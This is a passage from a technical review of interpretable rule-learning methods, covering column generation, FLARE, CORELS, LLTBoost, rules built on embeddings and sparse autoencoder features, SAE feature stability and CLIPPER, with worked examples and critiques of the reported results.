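RuleFit can only choose from the rules that its trees contain. In *Generalized Linear Rule Models*, Wei, Dash and colleagues (2019) keep the L1-penalized regression but search for new rules while fitting the model. They also penalize each unit of a rule's weight by λ₀ + λ₁ × (number of conditions), so a rule with three conditions has to reduce the error more than a rule with one.

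The method first converts every column into yes-or-no conditions, using a set of thresholds for numeric columns. It starts with all single-condition rules and finds the best points for them. For each example, it calculates the residual, the prediction minus the actual outcome. A rule that isn't yet in the model is worth adding if the residuals of the examples it covers are large and mostly have the same sign. To test this, the method adds up those residuals, divides by n, and checks whether the absolute value of the result exceeds the rule's penalty per point.

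Suppose that a clinic's current ruleset gives each of 50 patients a 10% chance of missing their appointment, but 20 of them miss it. Their residuals sum to 5 − 20 = −15. Dividing by n, which is 1,000 patients, gives −0.015. If λ₀ is 0.005 and λ₁ is 0.003, a rule that selects these 50 patients with two conditions has a penalty of 0.011 per point. This is smaller than 0.015, so the method adds the rule. If the rule needed four conditions to select the same patients, its penalty would be 0.017 and the method would not add it.

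Finding the best missing rule is still a hard search problem. Wei and colleagues solve it with integer programming, a general technique for optimizing yes-or-no choices, or with a faster approximate search. After adding a rule, they recalculate all the points, so rules from earlier rounds can gain points, lose them or disappear. This technique is called column generation. If an exact search finds no rule worth adding, the current points are the best possible for the penalized problem, even though the method has individually examined only a tiny fraction of the possible rules. In practice, the method may run out of time before reaching that point. Wei and colleagues finish by recalculating the points without the penalty, because the penalty makes the points too small.

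They also remove a redundancy that RuleFit leaves in. Everyone is either "under 34" or "34 or over", so a model with a constant needs only one of the two rules. Dropping one rule from each such pair seems to be part of why their models are simpler than RuleFit's at the same accuracy.

### FLARE: learning rules by gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect the error, and moves all the numbers a little in the direction that reduces it. FLARE, which *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* introduced in November 2026, learns rules and points in this way. Yes-or-no conditions provide no gradient, so FLARE uses conditions that can be partly true. It divides each numerical column into overlapping labels, seven by default, such as "young" and "young adult" for age. A 27-year-old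 is "young" to a degree of 0.92 and "young adult" to a degree of 0.08. The degrees always sum to 1, and training can adjust where one label changes into the next. A rule has at most three conditions, and its degree is the product of their degrees.

Gradient descent also has trouble choosing which column a condition should use. FLARE keeps a number for each candidate column and uses the column with the highest one. Raising the number for "age" from 0.40 to 0.41 has no effect on the prediction unless it becomes the highest, so the gradient is usually zero. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, each condition uses only its chosen column and label. In the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, FLARE instead treats each condition as a mixture of all the candidates, so the gradient still shows whether columns it hasn't chosen would help. The mixture starts out treating all candidates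 equally and gradually shifts towards the chosen one.

Because its forward pass is discrete, FLARE trains the same rules that people will later read. Some other methods train a soft model and then convert it into rules, which may predict differently from the trained model.

The paper illustrates FLARE with a record from the census income data. The person is a 27-year-old woman with a master's degree who has never married, doesn't live with family and works 40 hours a week. A positive score means she earns $50,000 or less.

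| Rule | Points | Degree | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.13 | – | −1.13 |
| Relationship is "not in family" | +1.79 | 1.00 | +1.79 |
| Age is young | +1.13 | 0.92 | +1.04 |
| Age is young or younger AND never married AND weekly hours are fairly high or lower | +0.87 | 0.92 | +0.80 |
| Education is postgraduate | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Sex is female | +0.33 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Weekly hours are low or lower | +1.16 | 0.19 | +0.22 |
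| Age is young adult | +0.47 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| 28 other rules | – | 0.10 or less each | +0.47 |

The contributions add up to 2.83, or 2.85 before rounding, so FLARE predicts the lower income. Her degree counts against this prediction, but her age and household outweigh it. The last row shows a drawback of graded conditions. With yes-or-no conditions, most of the 28 rules would not apply. Here each applies slightly, and together they contribute more than the rule about her sex. Anyone checking the whole calculation would have to go through 35 rules.

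The default version of FLARE is much larger. It averages eight models with 120 rules each. Because each model is a sum, the average is also a single weighted ruleset, with up to 960 rules. Most of these rules have only one condition. A smaller version uses a single model with at most 40 rules and is somewhat less accurate. The design strongly emphasizes the points because experiments with random rules suggested that good points matter more than well-chosen conditions.

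### CORELS: a provably optimal rule list

None of these methods guarantees the most accurate model with a given number of rules. SLIPPER and FLARE may settle for a ruleset that a different search would have beaten. Wei and colleagues can sometimes prove that their points are optimal, but for a penalty on points, which isn't the same as a limit on the number of rules. CORELS does penalize the number of rules directly. It gives up points to do so, and produces a rule list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, define the best list as the one that minimizes:

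R = share of training examples it gets wrong + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the training examples to be worth including.

There are too many lists to check one by one. With 100 candidate rules, there are about 9 billion ways to choose and order five of them. CORELS can skip most of these because once a rule in the list has decided a case, no later rule can change the result. The errors of the first few rules are therefore permanent, and adding the penalty for those rules gives a minimum R for every list that begins with them. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 30% of the examples wrong, so its R is 0.33. CORELS then looks at lists that begin with two particular rules, which already get 31% of all examples wrong. Any such list has an R of at least 0.31 + 0.02 = 0.33, so none can beat the current best, and CORELS discards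 them all at once.

Other shortcuts reduce the search further. Every rule in an optimal list must decide at least a share λ of the examples, which excludes very narrow rules. If several orderings of the same rules decide the same cases, CORELS continues with only the most accurate one. Angelino and colleagues needed this last shortcut to solve most problems of a realistic size. Using it, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds on datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of examples, and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

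The proof that the list is optimal covers only the training data, one value of λ, and the candidate rules that CORELS received at the start. Someone has to divide numerical columns into ranges beforehand, and the list that predicts rearrest in Broward County uses ranges such as "age 18–20". A list with different age ranges might do better. The proof does show that the search didn't miss a better list made from the same candidates. If the best list is still much less accurate than a black box, the analyst knows that a longer search won't help and that the candidates or the type of model have to change.

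Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2024), in *Neural Rule Lists*, use gradient descent to learn the ranges, the rules and their order together. Nobody has to prepare the ranges, but the method gives no proof that the list is optimal. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends the search in CORELS to find the whole Rashomon set of rule lists, not just the best one.

### Conditions that combine several columns

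The methods described so far test one column per condition. This works badly when the outcome depends on a combination of columns, such as the sum of two. On a chart with one column on each axis, the boundary between the classes is a diagonal line, which thresholds on single columns can only approximate with a staircase. A condition on a weighted sum of the columns can follow the diagonal. In *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (2025), Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues learn such conditions with LLTBoost, a predecessor of the method in their 2026 paper.

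They give an example with genuine and forged banknotes, using two measurements from images of the notes, variance and skewness. A standard boosting method produces this ruleset:

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Constant | +1.46 |
| Variance above 0.295 | −4.58 |
| Skewness at least 0.975 AND variance between −0.918 and 0.295 | −12.7 |

LLTBoost needs only one rule besides the constant:

| Rule | Points |
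|---|---|
| Constant | +1.79 |
| 2.81 × variance + 1.5 × skewness is at least −0.28 | −3.85 |

The two rulesets make different predictions for some notes. If both measurements are 0, neither rule in the standard ruleset applies, so it gives a score of 1.46, while LLTBoost's ruleset gives −2.06.

LLTBoost builds a rule one condition at a time. The current ruleset's score is too high for some training examples and too low for others. To choose the weighted sum of columns for a condition, LLTBoost looks for a straight boundary that separates these two groups, giving more weight to examples with larger errors. This is an ordinary classification problem, which L1-penalized logistic regression can solve approximately. LLTBoost starts with a single column and adds another only if it clearly improves predictions on separate validation data. After each new rule, it recalculates the points of all the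 rules.

Behzadimanesh and colleagues compared LLTBoost with three other methods on ten datasets. It matched their prediction error with a less complex ruleset on all ten, and on seven it cut the complexity by more than half. The researchers counted one point of complexity for each rule, each threshold and each column that a condition uses. By this count, the standard banknote ruleset scores 10 and LLTBoost's scores 4.

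This measure probably understates how complex weighted sums are. It counts the condition on 2.81 × variance + 1.5 × skewness as 3 and would count "variance at least 0.3 AND skewness at least 1" as 4, although most people would find the second easier to check. The count leaves out the numbers 2.81 and 1.5, even though the reader has to multiply by them. A weighted sum is also harder to put into words. "Variance above 0.295" describes a group of banknotes, but LLTBoost's condition describes a trade-off in which one unit of variance makes up for about 1.9 units of skewness. Such a trade-off may be meaningful if the columns belong together, such as two debts in dollars, but a doctor would find it hard to say whether a trade-off between age and blood pressure is reasonable.

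## How rules are learned from embeddings

A neural network that predicts an outcome combines the columns of a table, or the words of a text, into an embedding. A rule learner can treat the numbers in the embedding as ordinary columns and look for thresholds on them. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this with the records of 768 women, about a third of whom had diabetes. One of their rules predicts diabetes if number 5 in the embedding is above 0.44 and number 11 is at most −0.21.

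A computer can apply this rule to any patient, but a doctor can't tell what it means. LLTBoost's weighted sums are also hard to put into words, but they consist of named columns, so a reader can calculate how much a change in one column affects the sum. Each number in this rule depends on all eight columns of the patient's record through several layers of a network. The numbering is also arbitrary, so if the network were trained again from a different random start, number 5 would probably measure something else.

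One remedy is to translate the rule back into the original columns. Another is to build rules on the features of a sparse autoencoder, in the hope that people can name those features.

### Translating embedding rules into measured variables

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues translate rules in four steps. They first train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the diagnosis. The transformer turns each column of the patient's record into a list of numbers and adds an extra list that collects information from all the columns. For each patient, it calculates an attention weight for each column, which determines how much information the extra list takes from that column. The final version of the extra list, resized to 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers, is the patient's embedding.

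They then fit a decision tree to the embeddings. Each path through the tree is a rule, and they keep up to three rules per diagnosis. A rule must cover more than 5% of the training patients and be correct for more than 60% of those it covers.

The third step looks for the columns that drive the numbers in a rule. For each patient the rule covers, the method calculates:

s = |∂z/∂x| · |x|

Here z is a number in the embedding and x is the patient's value in one column. The first factor measures how much a small change in x would change z. Because the columns are standardized, the second factor measures how far x is from the average, so an exactly average glucose value adds nothing to the score for glucose. The formula doesn't work for categories such as sex, so the method combines it with the attention weights, which exist for every column. The five columns with the highest combined scores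 go on to the last step.

There, a small tree with at most two conditions per path learns from these five columns. Its task is to predict which patients the embedding rule covers, and it never sees the diagnosis. The path with the highest share of covered patients becomes the translated rule. For the rule about numbers 5 and 11, the translation is:

IF plasma glucose is above 127.5 mg/dL AND body mass index is above 29.8, THEN diabetic.

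A doctor can compare this rule with medical knowledge and apply it without a computer. On the test patients, it also scored much higher than the embedding rule, 0.83 against 0.66. The averages for all six datasets show the same pattern in four cases:

| Dataset | Records | Rules learned from the columns | Embedding rules | Translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (Pima) | 768 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
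| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 303 | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Severity of adrenoleukodystrophy | 184 | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| Diabetes (US health survey) | 253,680 | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Hospital readmission | 101,766 | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

The paper labels these scores "AUROC", but they are the balanced accuracies of single rules. The two measures are equal for one yes-or-no rule. A complete model can give patients many different scores, so its AUROC isn't comparable with these figures. The figures also don't show how well several of the rules would predict together.

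Translated rules do better than rules learned directly from the columns on five of the six datasets. The exception is adrenoleukodystrophy, a metabolic disease whose dataset contains 1,811 measurements, mostly of blood fats. Some of these fats indicate severity so clearly that a rule about them is almost always right, and going through a network only loses information.

### Why translations score higher than the originals

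Of the 80 translated rules, 67 scored higher than the embedding rules they translate. A perfect translation would cover the same patients and get the same score, so these 67 must cover different patients, which makes them different classifiers.

The main reason is probably that the translations are broader. They typically covered 15–40% of the test patients, while the embedding rules covered 5–15%. Suppose that 350 of 1,000 patients have diabetes. A narrow rule that covers 100 patients, all of them diabetic, identifies only 29% of the diabetics, so its balanced accuracy is 64%. A broad rule that covers 350 patients, 245 of them diabetic, has a balanced accuracy of 77%, even though 30% of the patients it covers don't have diabetes. Several narrow rules could still form a good predictor when combined in a weighted ruleset, so a low score for each embedding rule doesn't show that the embedding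 is poor.

Breadth also complicates the comparison with rules learned from the columns. The small translation tree gives covered and uncovered patients the same total weight, which favours broad rules. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues mention no such weighting for the trees that produced the other rules, and those trees could grow deeper. They instead attribute the embedding rules' higher scores to the transformer, which processes all the columns together and so identifies those that matter jointly, while an ordinary tree picks one column at a time. To test this, they could fit the same small, weighted tree directly to the diagnosis and see whether it also chooses glucose and body mass index, as it might well do.

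A smaller problem is that the test is not fully independent, because the third step ranks the columns using the test patients whom the embedding rule covers. The ranking does not use their diagnoses, and the small tree learns only from training patients. With eight columns this hardly matters, especially since glucose came first at all four embedding sizes. It could matter more for adrenoleukodystrophy, where about 37 test patients influence the choice of five columns from 1,811.

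On heart disease, the score fell from 0.985 to 0.717. One translated rule predicts disease if the patient's maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression, an electrocardiogram measure, is at most 1.4, which is medically surprising. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues attribute the drop to limiting each rule to two conditions, since the embedding probably combines small contributions from many columns. They also warn that the 0.985 may be partly due to luck, because the network was trained on only about 180 patients.

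The paper describes the translated rules as independently trained trees, not approximations of a black box. That description is fair if a hospital uses the translated rule to make the prediction. For cases like heart disease, however, the paper suggests using the embedding rule to flag patients and showing the translated rule as a "companion explanation". The translated rule would then be a surrogate, and Rudin's objection to surrogates would apply. The paper doesn't report fidelity, so readers can't tell how often the two rules agree.

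### Finding and naming features of text

A rule learned from text embeddings cannot be translated back into measured columns, because texts have none. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead look for features that a language model can describe in words. They used their method, HypotheSAEs, to study which headlines get more clicks, which restaurant reviews come with high ratings, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to.

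First, an OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the embedding with a few active features. The SAE learns from a single dataset, so it can be small. For restaurant reviews, it has 1,024 features, at most 32 of which are active in any review.

The second step selects features that predict the outcome. It uses a regression with an L1 penalty, as RuleFit does, and adjusts the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.

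The third step names these features. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes something that the first ten have in common and the others lack. It does this three times per feature. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, tests each description on 200 texts, and the description that best separates strong from weak activation becomes the name. For example, one feature that predicts more clicks is named "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared", and one that predicts fewer clicks is named "asks a question directly to the reader".

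To test the descriptions, GPT-4o-mini marks which of the 20 apply to each new text. A second regression then assigns points to each description. The resulting weighted ruleset has one condition per rule and no longer uses the embedding or the SAE.

Movva and colleagues compared this ruleset with a linear model that uses all 1,536 numbers of the embedding. They also measured the loss at each step between the two, and it occurred in a different place on each dataset:

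| Dataset | Score of the named rules | Where accuracy fell most |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | AUROC 0.69 | Replacing the embedding with SAE features (−0.08) |
| Restaurant reviews | R² 0.76 | Replacing the features with their names (−0.06) |
| Speeches in Congress | AUROC 0.70 | Keeping only 20 of 4,096 features |

R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for. For headlines, a larger SAE didn't help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines to learn from. For speeches, naming the features didn't make predictions worse, and a longer ruleset would probably have predicted better. The comparison may understate how much accuracy is lost by using rules, since a linear model is a weak black box to compare against. A network trained on the texts themselves might predict better than either the rules or the linear model.

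Each of the three datasets had 20 descriptions. When all 20 were included in a regression on new texts, 45 of the 60 descriptions still had a statistically significant effect, compared with 24 for the best of three competing methods. One competitor, which asks a language model to propose hypotheses from examples, predicted ratings slightly better, with an R² of 0.78. But its strongest hypotheses, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restate the rating.

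The rules from HypotheSAEs can also overlap. Of the 15 significant descriptions for restaurant reviews, six concern poor service or the behaviour of staff. A review that complains about a rude waiter may satisfy all six, so the points for any one of them are a poor measure of how much rudeness matters. RuleFit had the same problem with its rules about the number of rooms.

Another weakness is that the second step selects whatever predicts the outcome overall. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of speeches about national parks. These predict a speaker's party because some states have much more public land than others, although the parks aren't a partisan issue. Researchers who suspect such a pattern can subtract each group's average from the features and outcomes before the regression,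 so that the regression compares speeches only within groups. They can also give rare groups extra weight. In a test with differences planted in a rare group of topics, this raised the F1 score for recovering those differences from 0.23 to 0.53.

Subtracting averages fails if a difference changes direction between groups. In another test, topics typical of one set of bills before 2011 were typical of the other set afterwards, so the effects cancelled out. A regression that also included the product of each feature and the time period could recover both effects. Both corrections require the researcher to know in advance which groups matter.

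### XNNTab: a weighted sum of described features

XNNTab, the model for tables that predicts with a weighted sum of SAE features, keeps the SAE inside the predictor. After training the network and the SAE, Elhadri and colleagues retrain the network's final layer to predict from the SAE's reconstruction of the embedding. Because the SAE's decoder and the final layer are both linear, multiplying their weight matrices combines them into one layer, which gives each feature a single weight per class:

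score = Σ w_j · a_j

This resembles a weighted ruleset, with the activation a_j of feature j in place of a rule. However, the network and the SAE's encoder still compute the activation, which can be any non-negative number.

To find a rule for each feature, Elhadri and colleagues collect the training cases that activate it most and give them to Skope-rules, a program that searches for conditions separating them from all other cases. They accept a rule only if every training case it covers belongs to the collected group. They then choose the accepted rule that covers the largest share of the group.

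They compared XNNTab with other models on seven datasets, using macro-F1:

| Dataset | XNNTab | Network without SAE | Gradient-boosted trees | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.601 |
| Credit risk | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
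| Forest type | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
| Gestures | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 |
| Cars | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.358 |

The SAE barely reduces XNNTab's accuracy compared with the plain network, unlike the SAE for headlines. Gradient-boosted trees do better than XNNTab on six of the seven datasets, but usually only slightly. The readable models in the comparison are weak competitors, since they include no boosted or penalized rulesets such as SLIPPER or RuleFit.

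These scores come from predictions made with the activations, and nobody has measured how well the printed rules would predict in their place. Movva and colleagues ran this kind of test when they replaced features with their names. XNNTab would probably lose more predictive performance, because many of its rules cover only a minority of the cases that strongly activate the feature they describe. In the spam model, four of the five rules cover less than half of these cases. In the census model, coverage ranges from 24% to 82% across 15 features.

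Checking a single prediction can also take a lot of reading. On average, a prediction uses about three active features in the spam model, 29 in the census model and 115 in the forest model. Some features are near duplicates. For example, three rules in the census model describe unmarried people below a certain level of education and differ mainly in their age limits, which are 37.5, 34.5 and 31.5. Elhadri and colleagues suggest combining or removing such features in future work.

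### Rules over clusters

A rule can also refer to a group of similar embeddings. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) does this for measurements over time, such as electrocardiograms. Its system, NeurRL, cuts each recording into short pieces, turns each piece into an embedding and sorts the embeddings into five clusters. It also divides the recording into about ten regions. A rule's condition then has the form "a piece from cluster 2 occurs in region 1".

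A cluster number means as little as the position of a number in an embedding, but a reader can plot the pieces in the cluster to see their shape. Such plots show that one rule for electrocardiograms requires a falling line between time points 15 and 25 and a rising line between 30 and 40. The rule covers 89% of the recordings in the class it predicts, and 83% of the recordings it covers belong to that class.

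NeurRL learns the embeddings, clusters and rules together by gradient descent, so the clusters can adapt to suit the rules. During training, the conditions have weights between 0 and 1. Afterwards, the system turns the conditions with large weights into yes-or-no rules and drops the others. This lowered average accuracy over 13 datasets from 89.1% for the network to 84.2% for the extracted rules. The true loss may be larger, because Gao and colleagues used the test data to decide which rules were precise enough to keep.

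### When the names are wrong

A rule about an SAE feature can inform a reader only if the feature is described accurately. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten descriptions for each of 20 features of restaurant reviews, then compared the best and worst description of each feature. The ruleset had an R² of 0.76 with the best descriptions and 0.61 with the worst. For one feature, the best description was about disputes over bills or refunds, which are associated with low ratings. The worst was about restaurants trying to respond to a problem, which is almost unrelated to the rating.

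They also proved a limit on how much a bad description can cost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, with outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then:

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the described property, share of texts where the feature is inactive)

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the feature is active. Suppose S is 0.30 for a feature, and the feature and its description each apply to 10% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.95, δ is about 0.06, so S for the description is at least 0.24. If both are 0.79, this lower bound falls to about 0.07. In the experiment with ten descriptions per feature, the best description typically had an F1 score of 0.79. That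 test used only reviews with strong or weak activation, leaving out the less clear cases in between. The formula therefore shows why good descriptions matter, but in practice the lower bound is often too low to guarantee much.

Ready-made feature descriptions also need checking. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE that came with more than 61,000 of them. In one test on answers that a model had written in different tones, the feature that stood out for the "organized" tone had a description about "Q/A transition points in educational content". To compare the behaviour of different AI models, they first had a language model rewrite the descriptions of the 200 most relevant features, then had another check the resulting hypotheses against every response.

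The main reply to this objection is that a name is easy to test. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers can mark the described property directly in the data and see whether it predicts the outcome. If the name was wrong, the test will usually show it. This protects the predictions of HypotheSAEs, because its final ruleset uses the marked properties. XNNTab keeps using the activations, so an accuracy test can't expose a misleading rule.

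### When retraining produces different features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random initialization. Only 30% of the features were shared. The paper concluded that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of an embedding, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

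Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing these unstable features damaged the reconstructed embedding and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed. Descriptions of unstable features more often concerned fragments of words, while those of stable features tended more towards phrases and broader meanings.

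The unstable features from different SAEs pointed in different directions individually, but together they occupied much the same part of the embedding space. Similarly, one map of a city can use north and east as its axes while another uses north-east and south-east. Both can describe every location, though they share no axis. Which individual features an SAE learns is therefore partly a matter of chance, but this kind of instability doesn't mean that the SAE has picked up noise.

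The share of features that are stable depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs at each of three settings on the small language model Pythia-70m. They counted a feature as stable if both of the other SAEs contained a close match. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. Longer training raised the share at the two lower settings.

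Studies also define a match in different ways, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder weights match.

Researchers can partly deal with the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. It reconstructed embeddings about as well as an ordinary SAE. Lim and colleagues found a check that takes less compute because it needs only one training run. They predicted, with an AUROC of 0.87, whether a feature was stable from six statistics about it. The most useful statistic was how close the feature's direction is to those of its nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

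It is unclear how far these figures apply to HypotheSAEs, whose SAEs are much smaller and are trained on at most 200,000 texts. If its features are unstable, a second run might produce a different list of 20 rules. A rule that passes its test on new texts would still be a good predictor, but a property's absence from the list would not show that it is unimportant. Instability would be more serious for XNNTab, because its features are supposed to explain its predictions. Two training runs could give different reasons for the same prediction about the same person. Elhadri and colleagues don't report whether this happens.

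### The network behind the features

In XNNTab, the network and the encoder determine which features are active for each new case. A reader can follow how the activations add up to a prediction, but not how they were produced, so the model is not fully interpretable even if every feature is stable and well named.

SAEs have also done poorly in tests where the concept is known in advance. In one study that Peng and colleagues discuss, researchers tried to detect 113 properties of texts, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the embedding. This is unsurprising, since SAE features are calculated from the embedding and can't add information to it. Partly because of such results, a team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority.

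Peng and colleagues reply that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For instance, researchers might use an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about surprises get more clicks. They can then check headlines for surprises directly and discard both the SAE and the embedding. The encoder's opacity then matters only for how they found the rule.

This reply works for HypotheSAEs, but not for XNNTab, which needs its encoder for every prediction. Even in HypotheSAEs, someone has to decide whether a headline refers to being surprised. People could do this for a few hundred headlines, but Movva and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which is itself a black box, for the 10,000 reviews in their test.

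## Rules written or judged by language models

HypotheSAEs needs a language model for every prediction, while CLIPPER needs one only during training, to write each rule as code. A reader can therefore trace every step from the input to CLIPPER's score. But code can only test for what someone can define precisely, so other methods use rules written as sentences and have a language model judge whether each one applies.

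### How CLIPPER writes a rule

CLIPPER takes over SLIPPER's boosting procedure, but it asks a language model for each rule instead of searching for conditions. A round has five steps:

1. CLIPPER draws up to 100 training examples, preferring those with large weights.
2. The language model receives these examples as a table, with their labels and weights, and writes one rule as a short Python function. The prompt asks for conditions joined by "and" that pick out a large group of mostly positive examples.
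3. CLIPPER runs the function on all the training data and adds up the weights of the positives and negatives it covers, p and q.
4. It accepts the rule if √p − √q is larger than for the default rule, and calculates the rule's points from p and q. Otherwise it adjusts the constant.
5. It reweights the examples, as SLIPPER does, and starts the next round.

The third step guards against rules that fit only the 100 examples in the prompt. Some versions of CLIPPER also give the model information from beyond this sample. The model can submit up to six draft rules and receive the p and q of each ("coverage queries"), or it can receive a table of the best single condition for each column, found by SLIPPER's search ("hints").

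In one run on the census data, the model first tested a rule for married people with at least a bachelor's degree, then narrowed it to those who work at least 40 hours a week and are at least 30 years old. This final rule has p = 0.141 and q = 0.016, which gives it about 1.04 points towards an income above $50,000. The model had also tested a rule for capital gains above $7,000, which covered nobody with a lower income (p = 0.100, q = 0). The capital gains rule was better by SLIPPER's measure, with a √p − √q of 0.316 against 0.250, but the model didn't choose it. In another printed example, about customers leaving a phone company, the model again passed over better drafts. The model proposes sensible rules but doesn't reliably choose the best one it has tested.

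### Results on tables

Kumar and colleagues built on SLIPPER because it seemed the strongest of the 12 learners they had compared, in 4,510 runs on topics ranging from credit to drinking water. In their tables, however, RuleFit and boosted stumps (a sum of 15 single-split decision trees) did slightly better on average. Kumar and colleagues class both as ensembles rather than rule learners and leave them out of the main comparison with CLIPPER.

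| Learner | Average error with 250 examples (eight datasets) | Average error with 1,200 examples (seven datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Boosted stumps | 22.4% | 21.7% |
| CLIPPER with hints | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| CLIPPER, sample only | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| SLIPPER | 23.1% | 22.0% |
| CORELS | 24.3% | 23.0% |

On tables, CLIPPER is about as accurate as the best older methods, but not clearly better. Its advantage over SLIPPER is more consistent. When both methods saw only 100 examples per round, CLIPPER had the lower average error at all nine training set sizes. SLIPPER normally searches all the data. CLIPPER without hints beat that version only up to about 500 training examples, while CLIPPER with hints beat it at every size except the largest, 2,000. On a separate group of datasets, increasing the examples per prompt from 100 to 400 raised CLIPPER's error slightly, apparently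 because the model is worse at estimating statistics from long tables.

The hints also make the rulesets longer. With 2,000 training examples, CLIPPER averaged 9.6 rules without hints and 16.0 with them, compared with 8.9 for SLIPPER. When the model had both hints and queries, rulesets ranged from 1 to 74 rules.

### The renaming test

A language model may have learned from its training text that people with degrees tend to earn more, whereas SLIPPER has to find this in the data. To test whether such background knowledge helps, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of all datasets, columns, categories and classes with meaningless labels such as "a01" and "v1", but left the numbers in the tables unchanged. With 250 training examples, CLIPPER's average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%, which is worse than SLIPPER's 23.1%.

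The effect varied a lot between datasets. Error rose by 2.2 to 3.3 points on four of them (drinking water, phone customers, rearrest and census income), but fell by 2.2 points for predicting who goes to college. The average suggests that background knowledge helps. But renaming the columns also makes the datasets harder to recognize, so the average could also reflect memory of them. Researchers study these datasets often, and the model's training data may include analyses of them.

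Some methods rely much more on background knowledge. In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024), a language model writes a whole decision tree from the column names without seeing any data. This works only if the names are meaningful. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) continues this work for tables with only a few labelled examples.

### Results on text

CLIPPER's advantage is much larger on text. Kumar and colleagues tested it on two collections of spam and three of customer reviews. In one version, CLIPPER could use regular expressions on the raw text. In another, it could only test whether certain words occur, like SLIPPER. They also used a collection of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized them. The table shows the error with 750 training examples:

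| Learner | Spam and reviews (average) | Economics abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER, raw text | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| CLIPPER, words only | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| HS-Tree (a decision tree) | 21.3% | 13.4% |
| SLIPPER, words only | 26.0% | 8.4% |

On spam and reviews, most of the gain over SLIPPER comes from choosing better words, since regular expressions lower the error by only another 1.6 points. Part of the gap is due to the YouTube comments dataset, where SLIPPER did worse with 750 examples (34.0% error) than with 100 (23.4%). Without that dataset, the gap would still be large, with average errors of about 16% for CLIPPER on raw text and 24% for SLIPPER.

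CLIPPER did less well on the economics abstracts. With words only, it made slightly more errors than SLIPPER, although it had made fewer with 50 examples (13.6% against 17.7%). One possible reason for the weaker result is that the model had memorized some of the older datasets. Another is that the task was to recognize papers that use machine learning. A few technical terms identify these papers, and an ordinary search can find those terms once it has enough examples.

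CLIPPER's rules can also return a value instead of a yes or no. Kumar and colleagues used it to extract ages, sodium levels and eight other kinds of values from patients' notes. If rules return different values, CLIPPER picks the one with the most points. Rules from an inexpensive model reached an F1 score of 93.7 out of 100, close to the 95.3 reached by search patterns that the researchers had written with a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1. But the rules for a single kind of value were typically about 80 lines of Python code, so reading them takes time and knowledge of the language.

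### One rule at a time

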